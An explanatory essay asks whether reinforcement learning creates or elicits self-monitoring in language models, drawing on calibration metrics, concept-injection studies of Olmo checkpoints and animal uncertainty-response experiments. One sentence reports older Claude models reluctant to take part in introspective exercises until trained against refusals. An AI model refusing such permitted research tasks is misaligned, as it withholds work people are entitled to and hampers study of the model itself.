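# Does reinforcement learning create self-monitoring in language models or expose a latent capacity?

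## What self-monitoring is and when a language model could acquire it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant. These assistants can reply that they do not know something or state their confidence in an answer as a percentage, and in some experiments they have reported changes that researchers made to their internal states. Psychologists call such abilities metacognition in people and animals. Researchers disagree about where these abilities come from in language models. A model may form them while learning to predict ordinary text, or the later training may create them. The later training may instead teach the model only when to give certain replies, which resemble self-knowledge but do not involve any.

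A correct "I don't know" is not enough to show that a model monitors itself. Suppose a model declines to name the mayor of a small Moravian town in 1911, and would have got the name wrong. Anyone could tell from the question alone that the answer was obscure, so a model that had merely learned to decline questions about minor officials would have done just as well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) notes that people, too, may report low confidence because a question looks difficult, whatever they happen to know. This shortcut makes reports more reliable on average, but it is a judgement about the question. Psychologists therefore separate public cues, which an observer could also use, from private ones, which only the subject has. Also, if training rewarded the model for declining hard-looking questions, that reward could explain the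 refusal by itself.

### Monitoring and control

Metacognition has two parts. Monitoring is judging one's own memory or thinking, and control is using that judgement to guide behaviour. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an arctic fox, illustrates the difference with a student before an exam. The student assesses how much they have learned (monitoring) and stops studying when that seems enough (control). For a language model, a stated confidence of 60% would be a product of monitoring, and declining the question or looking up the answer would be control.

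Self-monitoring means using information about one's own knowledge, memory or processing to guide a report or an action. A model could have good information about its likely errors and still answer every question because its training favoured answering. It could also decline often, and at sensible moments, without monitoring itself.

That definition leaves out awareness. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), a review, describes a long disagreement over whether metacognition requires a subject to form thoughts about its own mental states, or whether a feeling of uncertainty that steers behaviour is enough. It also reports the psychologist Josef Perner's objection that behaviour can hardly distinguish being in a mental state from knowing that one is in it. An animal may respond sensibly to its uncertainty without knowing that it is uncertain. The question about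 training doesn't depend on settling this, since information about a model's own processing could guide its answers whether or not the model is aware of anything.

AI researchers use the word "metacognition" more loosely. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that the word has no agreed definition for language models and that many papers use it for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its own output. They also say it remains unclear how post-training affects metacognitive abilities.

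### The dolphin's third response

The methods for studying self-monitoring without relying on speech go back to an experiment on a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua, which the psychologist J. David Smith and his co-workers published in 1995. According to *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019), half of the trials presented a tone of 2,100 Hz, for which the correct response was "High", and the other half presented a tone between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, for which the correct response was "Low". Natua could also decline a trial by making a third response, which earned no food and moved him on to a trial that the experimenters had chosen to be easy.

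He easily identified low tones far below the high tone of 2,100 Hz. As the low tones rose towards it, he began to confuse the two, and at about 2,080 Hz, his threshold, he could no longer tell them apart. He declined most often near 2,085 Hz, roughly an eighth of a semitone below the high tone. On some trials he also swam more slowly, waggled his head or moved his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch rated this hesitation from recordings, and it rose and fell with pitch much as his declines did.

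Psychologists now call the extra response the uncertainty response. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) define the method by its mixture of easy and difficult trials and by the option to decline any of them. A subject that monitors itself should selectively decline the trials where it risks an error, as Natua did. But the same paper notes that tones near the threshold had also brought him time-outs instead of food, so he could have learned to avoid those tones as mildly unpleasant, without any sense of doubt.

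Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the Witness Stand*, treated the animals' uncertainty response as a "don't know" answer and compared it with human memory reports, which become considerably more accurate when people may withhold answers they feel unsure about. A language model that declines a question is also making an uncertainty response, and the same rival explanation applies. One useful difference from Natua is that developers can save a copy of the model after each period of training and test every copy.

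### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes such copies of its Olmo models and the data used to train them, so these models are a good guide to what each stage involves. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, scientific papers and other text. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training raises the probability of the token that follows. A shorter period of 100 billion tokens then concentrates on mathematics, code and question answering, and the result is the base model. The Olmo team included instructions and worked reasoning in this shorter period to prepare the model for later training, so an ability found in the base model may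 come partly from that material.

Everything afterwards is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers. It is still trained to predict text, and in the recipe for the earlier OLMo 2, the main difference from pretraining is that only the assistant's words count towards the loss (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026). The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model learned from about 2.27 million examples, many written by other language models. This matters for self-monitoring because an example answer of "I don't know" reflects what its writer did not know, and the model being trained may know the answer.

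Preference optimisation comes next, most often by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training item is a prompt with two answers, one preferred and one rejected, and the update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. For its reasoning model, the Olmo team used 200,000 prompts, with preferred answers from a large Qwen model and rejected answers from a much smaller one.

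Reinforcement learning (RL) is the last stage in this sequence. The model now writes several answers of its own to each prompt, and a program or another language model scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely. The Olmo 3 team ran this on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

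DPO is easy to mistake for a form of RL, and the mathematics gives some excuse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the standard objective of RL from human feedback, which is to earn as much reward as possible without drifting far from the starting model. They showed that a simple classification loss on a fixed set of pairs can pursue the same objective. But they call the method "RL-free", since the model generates nothing while it trains. In RL, by contrast, each score falls on an answer that this model has just produced, so the reward depends directly on what this model can and cannot get right. A pair of answers by two Qwen models holds no such information about Olmo. (The difference is smaller in the original DPO recipe, where the pairs are samples from an earlier version of the same model.)

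The claim that post-training creates self-monitoring is broader than the claim that RL does, and comparing a base model with a finished assistant can support only the broader one. Some post-training pipelines leave RL out, while others, such as the one for a variant of Olmo 3, apply RL directly to the base model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, MIT and elsewhere, tested successive public copies of OLMo-3.1-32B using concept injection. The researchers added a vector that stands for a concept, such as bread, to the model's internal activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The base model could not tell injected trials from ordinary ones. The SFT copy reported an injection more often when there was none than when there was one, by 11.5 percentage points. In the DPO copy, false reports fell almost to zero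 and correct detections exceeded them by 9.8 points. RL came after DPO, so post-training produced this ability, but RL cannot have been what first produced it. However, detecting an artificial disturbance is very different from knowing whether one remembers a fact, and the two abilities need not arise at the same stage.

### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

Testing each copy of a model requires measuring two properties of its confidence, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the psychologists' term for it, metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right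 answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance performance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

A model can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A states 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Model B states 99% on the 70 answers it gets right and 95% on the 30 it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 1, and a user who discarded every answer below 97% confidence would be left with no errors. But its calibration is poor, because its average stated confidence is almost 98% and its actual accuracy is 70%.

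Discrimination is the more informative of the two about self-monitoring. Model A needs only its average score, a single number that training could supply. Model B needs a signal that varies across questions with whether it answers correctly. That signal could still be a public cue, such as how obscure the question looks, so a high AUROC is necessary evidence but not proof.

Neither measure should depend on accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Park and colleagues asked models factual questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. A model that is right 90% of the time can reach 90% agreement between its self-reports and its results by always answering "Yes", with no information about any particular question. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came close to doing this, answering "Yes" to 96% of the questions about its knowledge. It was right on 92.7% of the factual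 questions, and its self-reports agreed with its results 90.7% of the time, the highest agreement among the three commercial models tested. But the published rates imply that it also claimed to know the answers to nearly nine in ten of the questions it got wrong. On a measure of discrimination that corrects for a general tendency to say yes, it came last of the three. A small open model, Qwen2.5 3B, scored higher than all three on that measure after special training, although it got barely half of the questions right.

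This is a particular risk when comparing a model before and after training. If training raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, a model that always claims to know will seem to have gained 40 points of self-knowledge. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that discrimination is also affected, because a subject's skill at the task limits how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. A difference in discrimination may therefore only reflect a difference in skill. Psychologists correct for this by expressing both in the same units, as meta-d′ for the confidence judgements and d′ for the task, and dividing meta-d′ by d′.

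### Three views and what they predict

On the elicitation view, self-monitoring already forms during pretraining, and post-training exposes it. The base model has information about which answers it is likely to get right but does not habitually report that information or act on it.

On the creation view, post-training builds self-monitoring that the base model did not have. Training creates a new process inside the network that takes the model's own state as input and uses the result to guide what the model writes.

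On the association view, post-training links rewarded responses to cues in the input, without self-monitoring. The model declines questions that resemble those it was rewarded for declining, just as Natua may have avoided tones that had lost him food.

| | In the base model | On a new task | When the reward changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Information about its own correctness is already there, in its probabilities or internal states | The trained response works wherever the base model had that information, after little or no further training | The model declines more or less often, but its confidence ranks its answers much as before |
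| Creation | Little or none, even with sensitive measurement | Transfer reaches as far as the new process is general, and broader training should extend it | Rewards that depend on accurate self-reports build the ability, and other rewards do not |
| Association | Nothing is needed beyond the ability to recognise kinds of question | The response fails where the familiar cues are missing or point the wrong way | Declines follow the reward, even onto questions the model can answer |

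A base model gives almost any string of words some probability, so whether an output is possible at all cannot separate elicitation from creation. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line at what a model can produce in practice with limited attempts and computation, which they call its accessible support. Training that makes behaviour within this support more frequent is elicitation, and training that extends the support is creation. Neither SFT nor RL is elicitation or creation by definition. When RL includes a penalty for drifting from the base model, the ideal probability of each answer is its base-model probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. With β at 1, an answer that the base model gives 1% of the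 time, and that earns five points more than every alternative, rises to about 60%. This large increase is still elicitation, because the base model could already produce the answer in practice.

The criterion is hard to apply to self-monitoring because every base model can produce the words "I don't know". If the elicitation view is right, the base model could produce them on the right questions before reinforcement learning, but a single reply cannot show that.

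A base model's failure to show self-monitoring does not settle the question either, since the model may represent a fact that its answers do not use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that simple classifiers could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from the internal states of every model he tested, yet several base models answered badly until post-training corrected them. Post-training can also have the opposite effect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and variants trained against refusals did better. Even a base model with no measurable information about its own correctness would rule out only the elicitation view for that ability. The creation and association views both allow for such a model, and their predictions differ only on new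 tasks and under changed rewards.

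## How learned associations can imitate self-monitoring in animals

Animal psychologists have their own version of the association view, which they have written as equations and compared with data. After the dolphin experiment, researchers gave monkeys, rats and pigeons an uncertainty response, which let them decline a trial. Many researchers took a sensible pattern of declining as a sign of self-monitoring, but by 2009 some had shown that a simulated animal without this ability produces much the same pattern.

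### Two criteria and a test for rats

Most of these studies used two criteria. The animal should decline more often on harder trials, and it should be more accurate on trials it chose to take than on forced trials, which it could not decline. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals* (2009), trace these criteria to a 1999 study of pigeons by Inman and Shettleworth.

Inman and Shettleworth used the comparison with forced trials to distinguish self-monitoring from learned associations. An animal could meet the first criterion by learning that certain stimuli often lead to errors and declining whenever one appears. They expected such an animal to be equally accurate with and without the option to decline. An animal that knows when it does not know should be more accurate on the trials it chooses to take than on forced trials, because the forced trials include some it would have declined.

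Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, applied this standard to three rats. Each rat had learned to press one lever after a short burst of noise and another after a long one. Scientific American's *Rat-Think* gives the ranges as 2 to 3.6 seconds for short noises and 4.4 to 8 seconds for long ones, so the noises closest to 4 seconds were the hardest to classify. After the noise, on two-thirds of trials, the rat could poke its nose into one opening to take the test or into another to decline it. On the other third, it had to take the test. A correct press earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining always earned three.

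The rats declined the test more often when the noise was close to 4 seconds. As the test got harder, their accuracy fell more steeply when they were forced to take it than when they chose to. Foote and Crystal concluded that rats know when they do not know the answer, which nobody had demonstrated before.

### Choosing the best payoff

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti accounted for the rats' behaviour with their behavioural economic model in *Metacognition in animals* (a different 2009 paper with the same main title). They had built the model to explain how animals time intervals, and it has no component for self-monitoring. It assumes that perception is noisy and that the animal makes whichever response brings the most reward given what it perceives.

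A noise of duration t produces an impression x, which varies from trial to trial around the logarithm of t with a standard deviation of σ. The rat has access only to x, and both short and long noises can produce the same impression. The expected payoff for pressing the "short" lever is therefore

Q(short | x) = P(short | x) × A

where A is the reward for a correct press. The probability comes from Bayes' theorem:

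P(short | x) = P(short) × P(x | short) / P(x)

When a noise seems to last 2 seconds, it was probably short, so pressing the "short" lever earns nearly the full reward on average. When it seems to last 4 seconds, either lever earns half the full reward on average. Declining earns three pellets whatever the rat hears.

On these figures, a rat never gains by declining. One of the two levers is always at least 50% likely to be right, so choosing it yields an average of at least three pellets out of six, and declining yields three. But the rats did decline. Jozefowiez and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, since many animals prefer a fixed amount of food to a gamble with the same average. They model it by replacing the reward A with A^c, where a value of c below 1 means that each extra pellet adds less value than the one before.

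The best fit to the rats' choices had c = 0.46. Six pellets are then worth 6^0.46, or about 2.28, and three are worth 3^0.46, or about 1.66. Declining has the higher expected value when the better lever's chance of being right is below 1.66/2.28, or about 73%. This threshold equals 0.5^0.46, because only the ratio between the two rewards matters.

The fitted value of σ was 0.38. With these two values, the simulated rat declines any noise that seems to last between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds, assuming all eight durations in the experiment are equally common. The equations then give the following results.

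| Length of noise | Declined when it had the option | Correct on forced trials | Correct on chosen trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 or 4.4 seconds | 47% | 60% | 66% |
| 3.0 or 5.4 seconds | 37% | 78% | 88% |
| 2.4 or 6.6 seconds | 23% | 90% | 97% |
| 2 or 8 seconds | 11% | 97% | 99% |

The simulated rat meets both criteria. It is more accurate on chosen trials because the same noise can seem longer or shorter from one trial to the next. If a 5.4-second noise seems to last 6 seconds, the simulated rat correctly presses "long". If the noise seems to last 3.8 seconds, the simulated rat declines instead of wrongly pressing "short". Declining removes about two-thirds of the errors it would otherwise make on noises of this length. Inman and Shettleworth had considered an animal that avoids particular stimuli, but the simulated rat declines based on how long a noise seems on each trial.

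The real rats differed from the model in two ways. They declined the easiest noises more often than it predicts, and they were more accurate on chosen trials only at the hardest durations, whereas the model predicts this advantage at every duration. Jozefowiez and colleagues remark that their model therefore shows better "metacognition" than the rats, and they consider the misfit irrelevant to their main point. They are right about the criteria, because one simulated animal that meets them without self-monitoring is enough to show that meeting them proves little. The misfit matters more if the model is meant to explain what the rats were doing. Jozefowiez and colleagues also chose c to match how often the rats declined, without measuring the rats' attitude to risk separately, so the model did not predict the overall rate of declining.

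### A constant pull towards declining

J. David Smith, who had led the dolphin study, published a similar model with co-workers in 2008, and Crystal and Foote explain how it works. Each response has a strength, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest. The "short" response is strongest for the shortest noises and weakens exponentially as noises seem longer, while the "long" response follows the opposite pattern. Declining has always earned food, so it has the same modest strength for every noise.

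Suppose the pull towards "short" starts at 1 for the shortest noise and halves with each fifth of the way along the scale, and the pull towards "long" does the same from the other end. In the middle, both have fallen to about 0.18. If declining has a constant strength of 0.25, it is the strongest response only in the middle fifth of the scale. The animal declines those trials because neither lever attracts it strongly there, not because it has learned which trials are hard. It does better on chosen trials for the same reason as the simulated rat in the payoff model.

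Crystal and Foote argue that earlier experiments could check whether an animal had learned to decline tests in response to particular stimuli, but could not rule out a constant tendency to decline them. Two years after presenting their own rats as evidence of metacognition, they accepted that the model applied to those rats.

The two models are similar. The main difference is that Jozefowiez and colleagues derive the appeal of declining from the size of the rewards and the animal's aversion to risk, whereas in the response-strength model it is a number fitted to the data. Neither model requires the animal to have any information about itself beyond how the stimulus seems to it.

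### Three confounds in the training

In their 2009 review, Smith and colleagues used the dolphin study to identify three features of these experiments that allow an associative explanation. First, the stimulus itself can become unpleasant, as the tones near Natua's threshold may have. Second, feedback after every trial let him connect each tone and response with its result. Third, a direct reward for the uncertainty response could make that response attractive whether or not the animal is uncertain, though Natua's only reward for it was the easy trial that followed. The rats' experiment had all three features, including three pellets for every decline.

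Researchers have tried to remove each confound, for instance by delaying feedback until the end of a block of trials. However, the psychologist Mike Le Pelley has also fitted an associative model to data from macaques.

Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that rewarding the uncertainty response directly is not a flaw. They imagine a test that pays $100 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. A person who knows that they don't know the answer should still guess, because a wrong guess pays the same as declining. An animal that monitors itself therefore needs a reason to decline. They are right that it needs an incentive, but the incentive need not be food. A time-out after each error can make declining worthwhile without directly rewarding it.

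In one experiment, six capuchin monkeys judged whether boxes on a screen were sparsely or densely filled with dots. In one version they could earn food by making a third response to boxes of middling density, and they learned this easily. In the other version the third response only let them skip the trial, and they hardly used it. The experimenters then raised the penalty for an error to a 90-second time-out, long enough for about 30 trials, and removed the easiest boxes, but five of the six monkeys still almost never skipped.

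Smith and colleagues conclude that declining depends on a signal that capuchins barely monitor, since animals that only maximised their rewards would have learned to decline. This counts against the claim that any animal capable of association will learn to decline difficult trials. But the middle response earned food and declining did not, so the result also fits the suspicion that direct reward sustains many uncertainty responses. The capuchin result therefore doesn't rule out that explanation for the rats, which earned food every time they declined.

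### Memory tests and the length of the delay

Memory tests seem to avoid the first confound, because the animal can decide whether to decline a test when nothing difficult is in front of it. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and then waited. On most trials, they could then choose to take a memory test or decline it. Picking out the same picture from a set of four earned a peanut, while declining earned a less attractive food pellet. The monkeys declined more often after longer delays, and one of them was also more accurate on the tests it chose to take.

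To extend their model to this task, Jozefowiez and colleagues treated forgetting as a loss of precision. The remembered stimulus blurs more as the delay D grows, with a standard deviation of d₀ + kD. This first version failed to match real monkeys, which kept declining more often as the delay lengthened. The simulated animal did so only up to a certain point, then declined less often.

The failure occurs because the simulated animal declines only when its impression falls within a fixed middle range, where neither answer has a high expected reward. When the memory is very blurred, impressions vary so widely that many fall outside this range. The animal then answers as confidently as it would with a fresh memory, although the impression is now only weakly related to what it saw.

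Jozefowiez and colleagues repaired the model by letting the animal use the length of the delay as a second cue. The animal can then learn separate payoffs for each delay, so it declines a wider range of impressions, and declines more often, as the delay grows. The repaired model is also more accurate on chosen trials. Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the full set of delays, which may be too few to learn new payoffs for each, but they had already trained extensively with two delays and could have generalised from those. One of the two monkeys was also no more accurate on chosen trials, which suggests that it used only the delay to decide.

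The same cue could explain the pigeons' behavior. They decline more after long delays but do not become more accurate on the trials they take. Smith and colleagues treat this result as evidence against associative accounts, because pigeons are good at associative learning and experimenters had given them food for declining, so any usable association should have produced the full pattern. Jozefowiez and colleagues answer that the delay is so conspicuous to a pigeon that the bird does not use the fainter cue of how the stimulus seems.

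The length of a delay is a public cue that can explain why an animal declines more often after a minute than after ten seconds. But it cannot explain how an animal picks out the trials it will get right from several with the same delay, so the model still needs the blurred memory. Since the modelers added the second cue only after the first version had failed, the model's success on memory tests is weaker evidence than its success with the rats. Their simulation also assumed, for simplicity, that the animal measures time without error.

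### Whether the payoff is an estimate of uncertainty

A defender of self-monitoring can reply that the behavioural economic model already includes self-monitoring, though its makers say it doesn't. The probability P(short | x) is close to 1 when a noise is clearly short and falls to 0.5 when the rat cannot tell, as a measure of confidence should. On this reading, a rat that declines whenever its better option is less than 73% likely to be right is applying a confidence threshold, and calling this a comparison of payoffs only changes the description.

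One answer is that a rat can behave as the equations describe without calculating any probability. It may have learned only that pressing a lever after a noise of about 4 seconds has earned about three pellets on average. That average combines the chance of being right with the size of the reward. Jozefowiez and colleagues describe the payoffs as something the animal learns, and note that their simulated animal always assigns a stimulus to a category and has no state of doubt.

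Another answer is that P(short | x) is about the noise, which makes it a primary representation. Crystal and Foote distinguish primary representations, which are about a stimulus, from secondary representations, which are about a primary one, and they count only secondary representations as metacognition. P(short | x) matches the rat's chance of being right only because the rat bases its answer on the same impression.

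The difference would matter if the rat's hearing suddenly became less precise. A rat that relied on past rewards would keep declining the same range of impressions and would answer many noises it had misheard, whereas a rat that monitored the precision of its hearing could immediately start declining a wider range. The first version of the model failed on memory tests for a similar reason, because it had information about the remembered stimulus but none about how reliable the memory was.

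The example also shows that a cue can be private without being about the self. An experimenter can measure how long a noise lasted but cannot tell how long it seemed to the rat on that trial. The rat's impression is private, but it is still an impression of the noise. The same argument applies to language models that have learned in training to state their confidence.

The defender's reply succeeds in one respect, because the model is consistent with rats responding to a graded signal that tracks their chance of success. Jozefowiez and colleagues agree that animals can judge the difficulty of a task. Smith and colleagues use this point against the common claim that animals decline trials because doing so brings the next reward sooner. An animal that declined every trial would often earn nothing, and one that declined easy trials would delay its food. Declining speeds up rewards only for an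 animal that can already pick out the trials it is likely to get wrong. A reward-based explanation must therefore include some signal of difficulty, and the disagreement is over whether that signal concerns the stimulus or the animal's own state.

### What a good fit can establish

Both sides use signal detection theory, a standard way of modelling judgements under noise. It places a subject's impressions on a scale divided by cut-off points, and impressions in the middle region lead to an uncertainty response. In their 2009 review, Smith and colleagues object to the common inference that an animal's behaviour must be simple and associative if such a model fits it. The theory does not specify what the scale measures, which could be the loudness of a tone, the strength of a memory or a person's conscious confidence. Such models also fit data from people who report their doubts in words.

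*Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) shows how learned associations can imitate self-monitoring, using one macaque's responses over about 3,000 trials. The macaque judged 60 densities of dots as sparse or dense and could decline to answer, which earned no reward. In an associative model, the animal became reluctant to answer at densities where it had often made errors, and declining had a constant appeal. In a metacognitive model, the animal declined when its impression of the density fell between two confidence limits. Each model had two adjustable parameters. The associative model's predictions differed from the macaque's response rates by an average of 1.9 percentage points, and the metacognitive model's by 1.4.

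They then fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, and the two differed by an average of only 0.13 percentage points. In further simulations, widening the gap between the confidence limits had almost exactly the same effect as raising the appeal of declining. The two models are mathematically equivalent on data of this kind, so a good fit doesn't prove that either process is at work.

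Jozefowiez and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite lesson about models. They call animal metacognition a theoretical problem, not an empirical one, and hold that any proof of it will come when a model with metacognition explains the data better than models without it. They also say that if their own model fails on some new task, the failure counts only against that model, because another associative model might succeed. They already expect difficulty explaining monkeys that learned to report confidence in a perceptual task and then did so in a memory task, where similarity between stimuli does little to explain the transfer. But if no failure counts against associative explanations in general, their success with the rats cannot be strong evidence for them.

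Some of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Crystal and Foote follow Morgan's canon, the rule that psychologists should not explain behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church reply that monkeys and people produce almost identical curves in some of these tasks, so it would be simpler to explain both the same way. Jozefowiez and colleagues accept the resemblance and suggest that an associative model might explain the human results too.

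Other experiments can distinguish processes that produce the same response curves. Smith and colleagues describe one in which macaques judged densities while performing a second task. The added load disrupted their uncertainty responses far more than their "sparse" and "dense" responses. If the uncertainty response were a learned reaction to the stimulus like the other two, the load should have affected all three about equally, so it probably draws on working memory or attention in a way that the others do not. Smith and colleagues do not claim that this amounts to human metacognition, and a process that needs attention could still be judging the stimulus rather than the animal's own uncertainty.

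## What controls on transfer and reward showed in animals and children

Models with and without self-monitoring can produce the same response curves, so experimenters tried to remove the conditions an associative explanation depends on. They withheld feedback, stopped rewarding the uncertainty response, or gave the animal a new problem where its old associations would help little. They also tested apes, monkeys and young children with no training in declining.

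### Withholding feedback

A monkey that gets food or a time-out right after each answer can learn which stimuli bring less food and more time-outs. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals* (2006), Smith, Redford and colleagues tried to prevent this. According to a 2009 review by Smith and colleagues, two monkeys judged whether boxes were sparse or dense, and could decline to answer. The boxes had 26 levels of density, with levels 1 to 13 counted as sparse and the rest as dense. Feedback came only at the end of each block of trials, when the monkey collected all the food it had earned and then sat through all its time-outs, so it could not connect a result with any particular box.

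One of the two monkeys still declined selectively. He placed the boundary between sparse and dense at level 9, well below the true one, and declined boxes less often the further they were from level 9 in either direction. He therefore declined levels 6 and 13 equally often, although he was 95% correct at level 6 and only 24% correct at level 13. An animal that avoided levels where it had rarely been rewarded should have declined level 13 far more often than level 6.

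But if the monkey had known which of his answers were likely to be wrong, he should also have declined far more often at level 13, where about three out of four of his answers called a sparse box dense. His declines tracked how close a box was to his own boundary between sparse and dense, and without prompt feedback he had little chance of learning that this boundary was in the wrong place. So a signal can come from the subject's own decision and still be a poor guide to whether that decision is correct.

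*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2010) combined delayed feedback with a change of task. A monkey that had learned to judge density might next have to compare the lengths of lines or decide whether an ellipse was round or flat. The monkeys kept declining the hardest trials. Smith and colleagues argue that associations from one task would have been useless in the next.

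Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, disagreed. He showed that a simple associative model of reinforcement learning could account for the key findings of that experiment and several others that researchers had cited as evidence against associative models. He also described the control more narrowly, saying that the monkeys met the *most difficult* trials only under deferred feedback. In the 2006 experiment, too, the monkey had brief periods of immediate feedback on the easiest boxes whenever he started a new range of densities.

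Even that much feedback may be enough for an associative explanation. Suppose it teaches a monkey to answer "sparse" at one end of the scale and "dense" at the other. Smith's 2008 model includes a constant tendency to decline, so the monkey would decline where both habits are weaker than that tendency, which is also where its own boundary lies. This would produce equal declines at levels 6 and 13 without any self-monitoring. Deferred feedback is therefore strong evidence against the explanation that the animal learned from its errors on difficult stimuli, but much weaker evidence against the explanation that it generalised from easy ones.

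### Declining without a reward

Foote and Crystal's rats earned food every time they declined, but the two rhesus monkeys in a 2006 experiment by Michael Beran and co-workers, which Smith and colleagues describe, did not. The monkeys judged whether an array contained more or fewer dots than a middle value that never appeared on the screen. If they declined, they received no food, hint or easy trial, only the next array at random. They still declined most often when the number of dots was closest to the middle value, where they also made most of their errors. The experimenters moved the middle value between 3 and 7 from one session to the next, so four dots could be difficult one day and easy another.

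This result shows that monkeys can use the response well without a direct reward, but in tasks of this kind they may still decline because they expect a time-out after an error.

### Public and private cues

Even without a direct reward, a monkey can see how difficult a stimulus is. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton asked what information animals had used in the best-known experiments. His answer relies on the distinction between public and private cues. A psychologist who wants to know whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has to search her memory. If a friend's six-year-old has a question about psychology, she doesn't need to search her memory to be confident that she can answer it, because she knows her own expertise and what six-year-olds tend to ask. The friend could predict about as well as she could whether she will answer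 the child's question, but has no such insight into whether she remembers the title.

Hampton lists three ways an animal could decline sensibly without private information. It could use features of the test, such as the pitch of a tone or the length of a delay. It could use its own behaviour, since animals tend to hesitate before errors and an observer could see the hesitation too. Or it could choose the uncertainty response because it has no strong urge towards any answer, which Hampton calls response competition. The dolphin's declines fit all three explanations, as well as introspection, Hampton's name for the use of private information.

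Hampton's own 2001 memory test comes close to the better experiment these explanations suggest. Before the four test pictures appeared, his monkeys chose whether to take the test, so they could not yet have hesitated over the pictures, and no answer was available to compete with declining. The pictures were new every day. On some trials he showed no picture before the delay, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined the test.

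Hampton could not quite exclude the possibility that a monkey declines a test because it recognises from its posture or general arousal that it has not been paying attention. This would explain the trials without a picture only if the appearance of a picture is what makes the monkey attentive. He concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation, but only tentatively, because he reached it by eliminating alternatives and may have missed some. The trials without a picture are good evidence that the monkeys had not merely learned to avoid certain pictures, but they are weaker evidence for a private cue, since anyone watching could see that nothing had appeared. The stronger evidence for a private cue is that the monkeys did better on tests they accepted than on tests they had to take.

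A 1998 experiment hid the difficulty of each trial more thoroughly. Monkeys saw four random shapes, one after another, and then judged whether a test shape had been among them. Like people, they remembered the first and last shapes better than the middle ones, and they declined more trials when the test shape came from the middle of the list. Nothing on the screen showed where in the list a shape had been. But one monkey, Baker, also declined often when the test shape had not been in the list, although he was usually right on those trials. Hampton suggests checking whether he was slow to answer them, because slowness could have prompted him to decline even when it did not mean he was likely to be wrong.

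### Transfer to new tasks

A monkey that has learned to decline whenever it is uncertain should do so in a new task from the first session, while one that has learned to decline particular stimuli should have to learn again when the stimuli change.

Kornell, Son and Terrace tested this in 2007 using bets instead of declines. After each answer, but before learning whether it was right, a monkey bet a large or small number of tokens that it could later exchange for food. The monkeys first learned to bet on perceptual judgements and then faced a memory test. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a test in which they saw six pictures, then had to find the one that reappeared among nine. They made the large bet more often after correct answers than after errors. Response competition cannot explain this pattern, because the monkeys bet after they had answered.

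The transfer from perception to memory does not rule out that these monkeys relied on their own hesitation. Hampton points out that they were slower when they were wrong and when they bet low, so a rule such as "bet low after a slow answer" could work in both tasks. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022), different monkeys wagered time, and their wagers normally bore no relation to how quickly they had answered. A relation appeared only when the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, as if the monkeys had fallen back on the public cue of response time. This shows that monkeys can judge their answers without relying on response time, but it does not show that the monkeys in the 2007 study did so.

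The most detailed test of transfer is in Emily Brown's 2015 master's thesis, *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, an earlier account of work she later published with Victoria Templer and Robert Hampton. The test began with 12 monkeys, each of which had to find a circle of a certain size among three others, at five levels of difficulty. At the hardest level all four circles were identical, and the computer arbitrarily counted one as correct. A correct choice earned two pellets and declining earned one, so on these impossible trials declining yielded twice as much food on average as guessing. Eight of the monkeys learned to decline the hardest trials more often than the easiest. Some of the eight needed time-outs as long as four minutes to learn this, and the other four monkeys never did.

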